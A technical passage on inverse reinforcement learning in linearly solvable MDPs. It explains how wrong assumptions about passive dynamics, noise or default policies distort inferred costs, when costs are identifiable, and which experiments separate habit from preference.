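The forecasts also depend on the passive dynamics staying the same. Suppose the commuter first chooses between driving to this junction and taking a train, with equal passive probabilities. Both have a cost-to-go of 0.70 nats, so the commuter chooses each half the time. Then roadworks close route A. If the habit persists, overcoming it to take B has a control cost of log 5 = 1.61 nats, so the commuter drives to the junction only 29 per cent of the time. An observer who treats the closure as an infinite cost on A predicts this correctly.

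But perhaps the habit disappears with the road, and the commuter now takes B without effort. The cost-to-go at the junction falls to zero, and the commuter drives there 67 per cent of the time. An observer who also removes A from p̂ still believes that B costs 0.92, and so forecasts 45 per cent, predicting a fall in driving when driving increases.

### A spring mistaken for a preference

The same error can occur in continuous time. Suppose a spring pulls a particle toward zero with drift −αx, while noise of amplitude σ pushes it about. Nobody controls the particle, and it has no state cost. Dvijotham and Todorov include springs, gravity and friction in the drift. Suppose an observer instead leaves the spring out and assumes zero drift.

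The observer sees the particle move toward zero and attributes the movement to a push of −αx. An optimal push equals −σ² times the slope of the cost-to-go, so the inferred slope is αx/σ², and v̂ = αx²/(2σ²). For a process that never stops, the continuous-time Bellman equation with zero drift gives the state cost as

q̂(x) = (σ²/2)(v̂')² − (σ²/2)v̂'' + constant

The second derivative of v̂ is the same everywhere, so it only changes the constant, and

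q̂(x) = α²x²/(2σ²) + constant

With α = σ = 1, the observer infers that the cost at a distance of 2 from the centre is 2 nats per second higher than at the centre. The fit is perfect because h(x) = exp(αx²/(2σ²)) turns the true passive dynamics into the assumed ones as the time step shrinks. In one dimension, every error in the drift has this form, since any drift is the slope of some function.

If the particle is controlled and has its own state costs, the observer infers those costs plus the same quadratic term. Suppose a demonstrator on this spring likes being far from the centre, with a state cost of −x²/4. The spring is stronger than this preference, so the demonstrator still moves toward the centre on average, with a drift of −0.71x. The observer infers a state cost of +x²/4, which is the true cost with its sign reversed.

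Ignoring a drift away from the centre also adds the term α²x²/(2σ²) to the inferred cost. A person balancing on an unstable board has a passive drift of +αx. If the person only very slightly minds being off-centre, the optimal push is close to −2αx, which leaves a net drift of −αx. The person then moves just like the uncontrolled particle on the spring, so an observer who assumes zero drift infers the same costs for both. With α = 1, the observer estimates each control cost at 0.25 nats per second. The true values are zero for the particle and 1 nat per second for the person.

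Transferring the inferred cost to another agent causes harm here too. A robot acting for the uncontrolled particle in a place without a spring should do nothing, but if it is given q̂, it keeps pushing toward the centre, at an average control cost of 0.25 nats per second.

### The wrong amount of noise

Now suppose that the observer has the right drift but assumes a noise amplitude σ̂ instead of σ. Let k = σ̂²/σ². The observed push equals −σ²v', and the observer reads it as −σ̂²v̂', so

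v̂(x) = v(x)/k + constant

Putting v̂ and σ̂ into the Bellman equation gives the state cost:

q̂(x) = q(x)/k − (1 − 1/k)(σ²/2) v''(x) + constant

The first term only changes the scale, but the second depends on how sharply the cost-to-go v curves and can change which states look best. If v is quadratic, v'' is constant and the ranking of states is still correct.

An observer who assumes the wrong noise variance can misjudge both how strong a preference is and which positions are preferred. Suppose σ = 1, the drift is zero and the state cost is x⁶/2 − 3x²/2. The cost-to-go is then x⁴/4, and the demonstrator prefers x = 1 and x = −1, where the state cost is lowest. An observer who assumes twice the true variance infers a state cost of x⁶/4 − 3x²/2, which is lowest at about x = 1.19 and x = −1.19.

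Assuming the wrong σ also distorts forecasts, whereas overlooking a spring does not. Suppose the true state cost is x²/2 and σ = 1, so the demonstrator moves toward the centre with drift −x. Adding a known cost of x²/2 strengthens the drift to −1.41x. An observer who assumed σ̂ = 2 would have inferred a state cost of only x²/8. The added cost is large by comparison, so this observer forecasts a drift of −2.24x. Now suppose instead that the true state cost is zero and the original drift comes from a spring with α = 1. An observer who used the right σ but overlooked the spring would still correctly forecast −1.41x.

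The wrong σ also makes the fit worse. The scatter around each predicted step reflects the true variance, and assuming twice that variance lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.10 nats per recorded step. Over 1,000 steps the error is very clear, if the observer trusts the scatter as a measure of passive noise. The 2010 method for LMDPs does not make this check.

A wrong value of λ, the weight on the control cost, is less serious because it preserves the ranking of the state costs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a demonstrator whose reward includes an entropy bonus of known weight. Their guarantees extend to an observer who has the weight wrong, but with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model.

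### Errors that a state cost cannot absorb

Most errors in p̂ do not have exactly the form ph/c. On a grid of 100 non-terminal states with four possible next states each, the passive dynamics have 300 free probabilities, while h has only 99 free values. In the corridor, unusually, these two numbers are equal, so any p̂ that allows the same moves fits perfectly.

h cannot represent circulation, for example. Suppose a museum has three rooms in a ring, and visitors without a purpose go clockwise 70 per cent of the time. An observer assumes that both directions are equally likely. To explain why visitors in room 1 go to room 2 more often than to room 3, the observer must give room 2 a lower cost-to-go than room 3. By the same reasoning, the moves from room 2 require room 3 to have a lower cost-to-go than room 1, and the moves from room 3 require room 1 to have a lower cost-to-go than room 2.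 No assignment of costs satisfies all three conditions. If the visitors have no preferences, the best fit gives the rooms equal costs and predicts an even split, at a loss of 0.08 nats per transition.

In this symmetrical case the inferred costs are correct and only the predictions are wrong. The inferred costs are wrong too if room 1 has a café that makes its cost-to-go 1 nat lower than in the other two rooms. The observer's best fit puts room 2 at 0.65 nats above room 1 and room 3 at 0.90. Both differences should be 1 nat, so the fit makes them too small and makes two equal rooms appear to differ. Inferred costs are also distorted in continuous problems with two or more dimensions when the observer overlooks a swirling wind or current. If the controls act equally in every direction, an optimal push always points down the slope of v, and such pushes cannot produce a swirl.

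An observer may also assume passive dynamics that give zero probability to transitions that do occur. The full likelihood of such a transition is zero, which should reveal the mistake, but Dvijotham and Todorov's objective omits the term that would show it. They remark that the remaining terms depend only on how many transitions leave and enter each state, not on which starting state is paired with which next state. The algorithm can therefore run without any sign of the error on data that the assumed dynamics rule out.

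To see the effect, add a window to room 1 of the corridor, through which a person without a purpose would leave one time in 25. That person would otherwise stay or go to room 2 with equal chances, and room 2 is as before. Suppose the observer has 100 recorded departures from each room:

| From | To room 1 | To room 2 | To the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Room 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

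The observer's p̂ omits the window, so under p̂ all 90 arrivals at the exit can only come from room 2. The best fit therefore sets the probability of leaving room 2 by the exit at 0.9 instead of 0.8. The true state costs are 0.47 for room 1 and 0.22 for room 2, but the observer infers 0.22 and 1.20. If ten more people had used the window instead of staying, the fit would have had to match 100 exits from 100 departures, and v̂ for the exit would have fallen without limit.

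The opposite mistake is to include transitions that the demonstrator cannot make. If p̂ gives someone an even chance of going into town and they never go in 100 days, adding one to each count gives odds of 101 to 1 for staying home, and the observer infers that town is 4.6 nats worse than home, when perhaps there was no bus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, means of transport that the person can't use, or activities missing from the model. If town can be reached only from home, the mistake does not worsen the fit.

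### Rewards that depend on actions

If the inferred reward can depend on the action as well as the state, it can absorb any error in the default policy, as long as the true and assumed defaults allow the same actions. Suppose a demonstrator with reward r(s, a) incurs a KL cost with weight ε for departing from a default π₀, and the observer assumes π̂₀ instead. Define

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε log [ π₀(a|s) / π̂₀(a|s) ]

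The KL cost relative to π̂₀ contains the term ε log π̂₀, which cancels the one in r̂. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward minus control cost as under the true reward and passive dynamics, so the demonstrator's behaviour is also optimal in the observer's model. In the museum, with ε = 1, r̂ includes a bonus of 0.34 nats for going clockwise and a penalty of 0.51 nats for going the other way. The model now fits the behaviour perfectly, but the observer believes that visitors enjoy going clockwise.

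Chen and colleagues compared a uniform with a normal reference policy on three simulated tasks. They conclude that changing the reference changes how the reward should be interpreted and can alter the recovered reward. Their demonstrators were controllers trained with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. This bonus is equivalent to a uniform reference, so the uniform version should be closer to the truth on all three tasks, yet the normal version earned a higher return with the hopper, a one-legged robot. In other tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the recovered reward directly with the true one and found an average correlation of 0.77. Doing the same for both references would have shown more about the distortion than the returns do.

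### General results on wrong behavioural models

Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes an observer can make about the link between rewards and behaviour and still infer an acceptable reward. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They study ordinary Markov decision processes and explicitly exclude LMDPs, but one of their standard models is equivalent to a KL cost on actions with a uniform default.

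For that model, maximum causal entropy, they prove that the only mistake that always preserves the ranking of policies is a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. Assuming the wrong default is a different mistake, because even when all rewards are zero, a demonstrator with a non-uniform default behaves differently from a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with a different weight. So an observer who assumes a uniform default cannot be sure of ranking policies correctly, as the commuter example shows.

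Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value under optimal behaviour. Under this model the weaker standard tolerates many more mistakes, because the observer still finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. For a single choice like the commuter's, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy agree, and the condition holds as long as the habit is weaker than 73 per cent. But any fixed habit violates the condition for some costs, because it outweighs a small enough difference in cost between the routes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer instead assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally, no mistake in that model is safe, except in trivial cases.

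Their most pessimistic results concern the environment. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. If the observer has either the transition probabilities or the discount factor even slightly wrong, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible for any of the three models.

Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the demonstrator gains 1,000 in one and loses 1,000 in the other. The two cancel, so this part of the reward has no effect on behaviour and can't be inferred from it. If the true probability of the good state is 0.51, however, the same rewards make the action worth 20. A tiny error in the probabilities can therefore have a large effect if the rewards are large and almost cancel.

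These results describe the worst case, and the formula for q̂ shows that small errors in the passive dynamics can have small effects. When p̂ = ph/c and log h lies between −0.05 and 0.05 everywhere, no non-terminal state cost is wrong by more than 0.1 nats. The measure that Skalse and Abate use also does not depend on the size of rewards, so a preference of 0.01 nats in the wrong direction counts as a complete reversal. They acknowledge a related limitation of their result that no continuous model is safe against small errors in the observed policy. Its proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

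Even with the right behavioural model, a reward inferred in one environment may fail in another. Skalse and Abate prove that their three models cannot guarantee the right optimal policy after any change in the transition probabilities. Villin and colleagues explain that demonstrations in a single environment reveal only some components of the reward, and that the inferred reward transfers only to environments where behaviour depends on largely the same components. An LMDP avoids this ambiguity by restricting costs to states and fixing p, so if p is right, the inferred state costs can be applied to an agent with different passive dynamics. If p is wrong, the observer would still get a single answer and have no reason to suspect that it would not transfer.

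## What data can separate passive dynamics from cost

A model with the wrong passive dynamics can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong costs. The observer therefore needs either data that can separate the passive dynamics from the costs or an assumption to use in place of such data.

### What is unique when the passive dynamics are known

Suppose first that the observer knows p and has enough recordings to know the demonstrator's transition probabilities exactly. Behaviour in state x then gives the difference in cost-to-go between any two states that can follow x. Two such states are linked. States connected by a chain of linked pairs are also linked, because the differences along the chain add up. When all states are linked, the observer knows v up to a constant, which cancels when computing q from v. The state costs are then unique, apart from a constant shared by all terminal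 states, or by all states if the process never stops. In the corridor, room 1 links the two rooms and room 2 links room 1 with the exit, which is why the earlier calculation recovered both costs.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a demonstrator with discounted state rewards and an entropy bonus. They also require either that actions have deterministic outcomes or that the demonstrator has as many independent actions as there are possible next states. An LMDP demonstrator always meets the second requirement, because it can choose any distribution over the possible next states.

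The condition fails if the states form two groups and every step leads from one group to the other. Consider a walker on a chessboard who must move up, down, left or right at every step. Black squares lead only to white ones and white squares only to black ones, so the walker never chooses between a black square and a white one. Now add a constant c to the cost-to-go of every black square. All the options at each white square become worse by the same amount, so the behaviour stays the same, but the inferred costs change:

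q(black) becomes q(black) + c, and q(white) becomes q(white) − c

A walker whose cost is 1 nat on every square therefore moves exactly like one whose cost is 2 nats on black squares and zero on white ones. (With a discount factor γ, the two amounts are c and c/γ.) The difference would matter if the rules later let the walker stand still, because only the second walker would have a reason to wait on white squares. If the walker can stand still on even one square while the observer is recording, the ambiguity disappears, because the walker can choose between the two colours from that square.

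One-way streets cause a similar problem. If one street leads only into a second, and the second has no other entrance, the observer can learn the total cost of the two but not the cost of each.

Uniqueness also depends on the assumption that costs belong to states. If rewards can depend on the action as well, n states with k actions each have nk rewards, but the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that the n missing numbers can be the values of any function v(s). For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus of weight one and discount factor γ, the reward

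r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

reproduces the observed policy π whatever v is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an early version of this result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward log π(a|s), as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. In room 2 of the corridor, this reward is −0.09 for leaving and −2.48 for turning back. A person with these rewards behaves just like one who wants to get out, but only because they like the act of leaving, whatever comes next.

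Recent methods add a criterion that selects one reward from the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses a normalisation, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares and prove how fast the estimate approaches its target as data accumulate. They state that the target is a representative of the compatible rewards, so their method does not show that the demonstrator has that reward rather than another.

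### When the passive dynamics are unknown

Now suppose that the observer knows the behaviour u exactly but does not know p. Choose any state costs q, however implausible, and look for passive dynamics that make u optimal. The formula for u* requires p(x'|x) = u(x'|x) G(x) / z(x'), and the linear equation gives G(x) = exp(q(x)) z(x). Writing y(x) for 1/z(x), which is exp(v(x)), we get

p(x'|x) = u(x'|x) exp(q(x)) y(x') / y(x)

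These probabilities sum to 1 if

y(x) = exp(q(x)) Σ u(x'|x) y(x')

with y = exp(q) at terminal states. The solution is the average of exp(total q) over paths that start at x and follow the observed behaviour. As long as this average is finite, passive dynamics exist that make the behaviour optimal for q. The condition is also necessary, because under optimal behaviour the average can never exceed exp(v(x)).

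The table applies the formula to the corridor. The demonstrator moves on from room 1 three times in four and leaves room 2 by the exit eleven times in twelve. The exit has zero cost.

| State cost of each room | Passive chance of moving on from room 1 | Passive chance of leaving room 2 by the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| −0.69 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

All three demonstrators behave identically. The first dislikes the rooms and works to get out. The second is indifferent to them, which is the zero-cost explanation that Kohjima and colleagues used in their proof. The third enjoys the rooms and works to stay longer, against a strong drift toward the exit.

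The behaviour does rule out some costs. The demonstrator stays in room 1 a quarter of the time, so a cost of log 4 = 1.39 nats or more per step there would make the average of exp(total q) infinite. Someone who disliked the room that much would stay less often, even if they would hardly ever leave without control. But the behaviour sets no lower limit on costs. If no state has a positive cost, the average never exceeds 1, so every pattern of zero costs and rewards is compatible with the behaviour.

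Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general impossibility result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. In their setting, an agent that maximises a reward inferred from behaviour may incur at least half of the worst possible loss.

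Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong answers. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Among the simplest explanations are a planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of zero, and a planner that looks one step ahead, paired with a reward for doing whatever the person did. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply.

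An LMDP makes a strong assumption of this kind. It fixes how the demonstrator turns costs into behaviour and leaves only the passive dynamics p unknown, but the reversed costs in the last row of the table still fit the behaviour under some choice of p. Preferring simple passive dynamics would lead to the true first row, but only because the example uses a fair coin in each room.

If rewards can depend on actions, even the upper limit on costs disappears, because such rewards can compensate for any wrong default that allows the same actions. In this setting, Chen and colleagues remark that demonstrations alone do not separate the reference policy from the reward. If costs depend only on states, the observer can at least reject some candidates for p.

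### A test of assumed passive dynamics

By the inverse formula, the observed log-odds of moving to state a rather than state b, minus the passive log-odds, equal v(b) − v(a), which doesn't depend on the current state. So if p̂ is right, the ratio of the observed odds of a over b to the odds under p̂ must be the same from every state that leads to both.

Suppose two junctions each lead to a park and a market. An observer records 100 visits by a person to each junction, and the person goes to the park 80 times from the first and 50 times from the second. If p̂ gives the park and the market equal probability at both junctions, the relative log-odds are 1.39 and 0. The standard error of the difference is 0.32, so the observer can confidently reject this p̂.

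The behaviour shows directly that the passive odds of going to the park are about four times as high at the first junction as at the second, but not how high they are at either junction, so all the assumptions in this table pass the test.

| Assumed odds of park to market, first junction | Second junction | Inferred advantage of the park, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
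| 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | −0.69 |

Passing the test therefore rules out only those errors in p̂ that a change in the state costs could not compensate for, so p̂ may still be wrong.

The test also works around loops, even when no two states share a pair of next states. In the museum, an observer who assumes even odds infers differences that add up to 2.54 nats around the ring, when they should add up to zero. On the grid of 100 squares with four possible moves each, about 200 of the 300 free passive probabilities can be checked this way.

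Cao and colleagues give a general version for demonstrators with an entropy bonus. The behaviour is consistent with state-only rewards exactly when a set of linear equations in v has a solution. There is one equation for each state-action pair but only one unknown for each state, so most behaviour would be inconsistent with such rewards. If there is no exact solution, they suggest the least-squares one, which in a certain sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

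The observer has to run the test separately, because Dvijotham and Todorov's fitting method uses only counts of arrivals and departures. With even passive odds, the method would predict 65 trips to the park from each junction. This matches the total of 130, so the observer would not see the problem from the fit.

The test can fail even when p̂ is right. The path from the second junction to the park may be muddy, so that the cost depends on the route rather than the destination. Or the data may come from several people with different preferences, some of whom use the first junction more.

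### Two tasks with the same passive dynamics

The observer can learn more from a demonstrator who performs two tasks with different state costs, q₁ and q₂, but the same passive dynamics. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two behaviours and let Δ(x) = v₁(x) − v₂(x). Each behaviour is the product of p and its own desirability, rescaled, so dividing one by the other cancels p:

u₁(x'|x) is proportional to u₂(x'|x) exp( −Δ(x') )

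This is the formula for optimal control with u₂ in place of the passive dynamics and Δ in place of the cost-to-go. The inverse formula carries over in the same way:

q₁(x) − q₂(x) = Δ(x) + log Σ u₂(x'|x) exp( −Δ(x') )

The observer can therefore calculate the difference between the two cost functions without knowing p.

To try this on the corridor, let both rooms cost log 2 in the first task, and let room 2 cost nothing in the second. In both tasks the demonstrator moves on from room 1 three times for each time it stays. It leaves room 2 by the exit eleven times for each time it turns back in the first task, and five times in the second. The exit costs nothing in either task, so Δ(exit) = 0. The odds in room 2 give Δ(1) = log(11/5), and the equal odds in room 1 give Δ(2) = Δ(1). Then

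q₁(1) − q₂(1) = log(11/5) + log( ¼ × 5/11 + ¾ × 5/11 ) = 0

q₁(2) − q₂(2) = log(11/5) + log( 1/6 × 5/11 + 5/6 × 1 ) = log 2

Both answers are right, and the calculation never used the fact that the passive odds are even.

The same formula applies when an observer uses ordinary behaviour as a baseline. If the people in the baseline have state costs q₂, an observer who treats their behaviour as passive recovers q₁ − q₂. For example, if the demonstrator and the people in the baseline dislike puddles equally and step round them, the observer will infer that puddles have no cost. A robot that uses this inferred cost and takes the baseline behaviour as its passive dynamics would still avoid puddles, but a robot whose passive dynamics make every move equally likely would walk straight through them. If the baseline is the demonstrator's own behaviour, Δ and the inferred cost are both zero everywhere.

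A crowd is harder to use as a baseline than one person doing another task. The average behaviour of people with different aims is generally not optimal for any single set of state costs, so the observer is no longer subtracting one cost function from another. The odds test may detect this mismatch if the crowd's behaviour is used as p̂.

All of this assumes that p stays the same between tasks. That is reasonable if p describes gravity or a street plan, but less so if it describes a habit that strengthens during the second task. The assumption also contradicts Lai and Gershman's theory, in which the default changes with the mix of situations.

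### Experiments that supply the missing information

To get from differences to the costs themselves, the observer needs at least one situation in which the costs are already known. The obvious way to get one is to record people who have no goal. The second cost function is then zero, and the difference is q₁ itself. The observer has to assume that people are indifferent during the recording and that their passive dynamics do not change when something is at stake. Equal costs in every state are not enough if the process can end, because a constant cost per step gives people a reason to end it sooner.

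The last move before a deadline can serve as a goal-free recording within the task. Suppose a game has a fixed number of moves, and each turn that begins on square A has a cost of 1 nat, while turns that begin on square B have no cost. Out of habit, the player would move to A 80 per cent of the time from either square. No turn follows the last move, so the player acts out of habit and goes to A 80 per cent of the time. On every earlier move, the player goes to A 59.5 per cent of the time. The log-odds of moving to A are exactly 1 higher on the last move than on earlier moves, and this difference is the cost of A.

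Cao and colleagues extend work by Kim and colleagues and prove a related result for rewards that can depend on actions. If the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the final reward, behaviour at different distances from the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. Seven steps are enough in one of their examples with three states. In the game, the player must also know which move is the last and must not change their habits as it approaches.

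#### Varying the rewards

An experimenter can also pay people different amounts. Suppose a person presses the left of two keys 60 per cent of the time without a bonus, and 80 per cent of the time when the left key pays an extra euro. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.39, so a euro is worth 0.98 nats to this person. The observer can then convert between money and control costs, which a single recording does not allow.

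It does not explain the original 0.41, which could come from a habit of pressing the left key, a liking for it, or both. More bonuses would not show which, because every explanation that fits the original behaviour also predicts the same response to a known change in cost. But they would test the model. If a bonus of two euros doesn't raise the figure to about 91 per cent, either the KL form is wrong or something else changed with the stakes, such as the weight on control or the value of the second euro.

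Outside the laboratory, the observer has to wait for rewards to vary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has changed little. Researchers who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax had to infer car buyers' preferences from a period when almost everyone faced the same high rate.

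#### Changing the environment

Changing where actions lead can separate habit from cost. Recall the commuter who, by habit alone, would take route A 80 per cent of the time, although A costs 1 nat more than B. Suppose route A is the left turn, and the city rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads to B. If the habit is one of turning left, the log-odds of a left turn are

before: log 4 − 1 = 0.39, or 59.5 per cent

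after: log 4 + 1 = 2.39, or 91.6 per cent

The average of the two is the strength of the habit, log 4, and half their difference is the extra cost of A, 1. Psychologists use the same idea when they counterbalance an experiment by swapping the positions of the options.

The calculation assumes that the habit is to turn left. If the commuter's habit is instead to take route A, wherever it starts, they will still take A 59.5 per cent of the time after the change. The observer would then conclude that there is no habit and that A is 0.39 nats better than B, the same mistake made earlier by the observer who ignored the habit.

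Cao and colleagues prove the general result for demonstrators with an entropy bonus. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities or the discount rates differ enough and the reward is the same in both. An entropy bonus amounts to a uniform default, so the theorem does not directly cover a commuter with an unknown habit. But a reward that depends on actions can absorb the unknown default policy π₀, as it did in the museum. With a KL weight of one, the true reward r is then replaced by

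f(s, a) = r(s, a) + log π₀(a|s)

If π₀ is the same in both environments, the theorem therefore gives f. When the true reward can depend on the action, no number of environments will divide f into its two parts. When it depends only on the state, the division follows from the fact that the default probabilities sum to 1:

r(s) = log Σ exp( f(s, a) )

The sum is over actions, and subtracting r(s) from f(s, a) leaves log π₀(a|s). So the reward and the default can both be recovered if the reward depends only on the state and the default stays the same when the environment changes.

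The environments also have to differ enough for the estimate to be stable. Suppose that, instead of swapping the routes, the city changes them so that the left turn leads to A 90 per cent of the time and the right turn leads to A 10 per cent of the time, and the commuter cannot influence these chances. The log-odds of a left turn then rise by only a fifth of the extra cost of A, so the observer has to multiply the observed change by five to infer that cost. With 100 trips before the change and 100 after, the standard error of the inferred cost is about 1.5 nats, compared with 0.2 for the full swap.

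Villin and colleagues study how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing an object's mass or friction is easy, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. Their algorithm first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They also prove that the error after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

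These guarantees require a reward that stays fixed and is a weighted sum of known features. They also require the expert to behave optimally in every new environment, apart from the random variation that an entropy bonus of known weight produces. A human operator may need time to adjust to a heavier object. Until then, the recordings reflect habits from the previous environment, and the method would treat those habits as evidence about the reward.

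#### Measuring effort

If an observer could measure the control cost directly, the measurement would also narrow the possibilities for p. Suppose that Todorov's coin lands Heads 27 per cent of the time and the observer knows that the demonstrator's control cost is 0.11 nats per toss. Two passive coins fit. One is fair, and the demonstrator exerts control to avoid Heads, which has a cost 1 nat higher than Tails. The other lands Heads only 10 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator exerts control to get more Heads, which has a cost 1.18 nats lower than Tails. The measurement gives the distance between u and p but not the direction, so the observer still needs to know whether the demonstrator is trying to get Heads or avoid it. With three or more outcomes, a single measurement leaves a continuous range of possibilities for p.

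The measurement would also have to depend only on the KL cost, with a fixed conversion into nats. Physical exertion does not meet this requirement, as the example of the stairs and the lift showed. Response times are a possible substitute, but in Lai and Gershman's tasks they correlated too loosely with control for an observer to infer the KL cost of one person's single choice.
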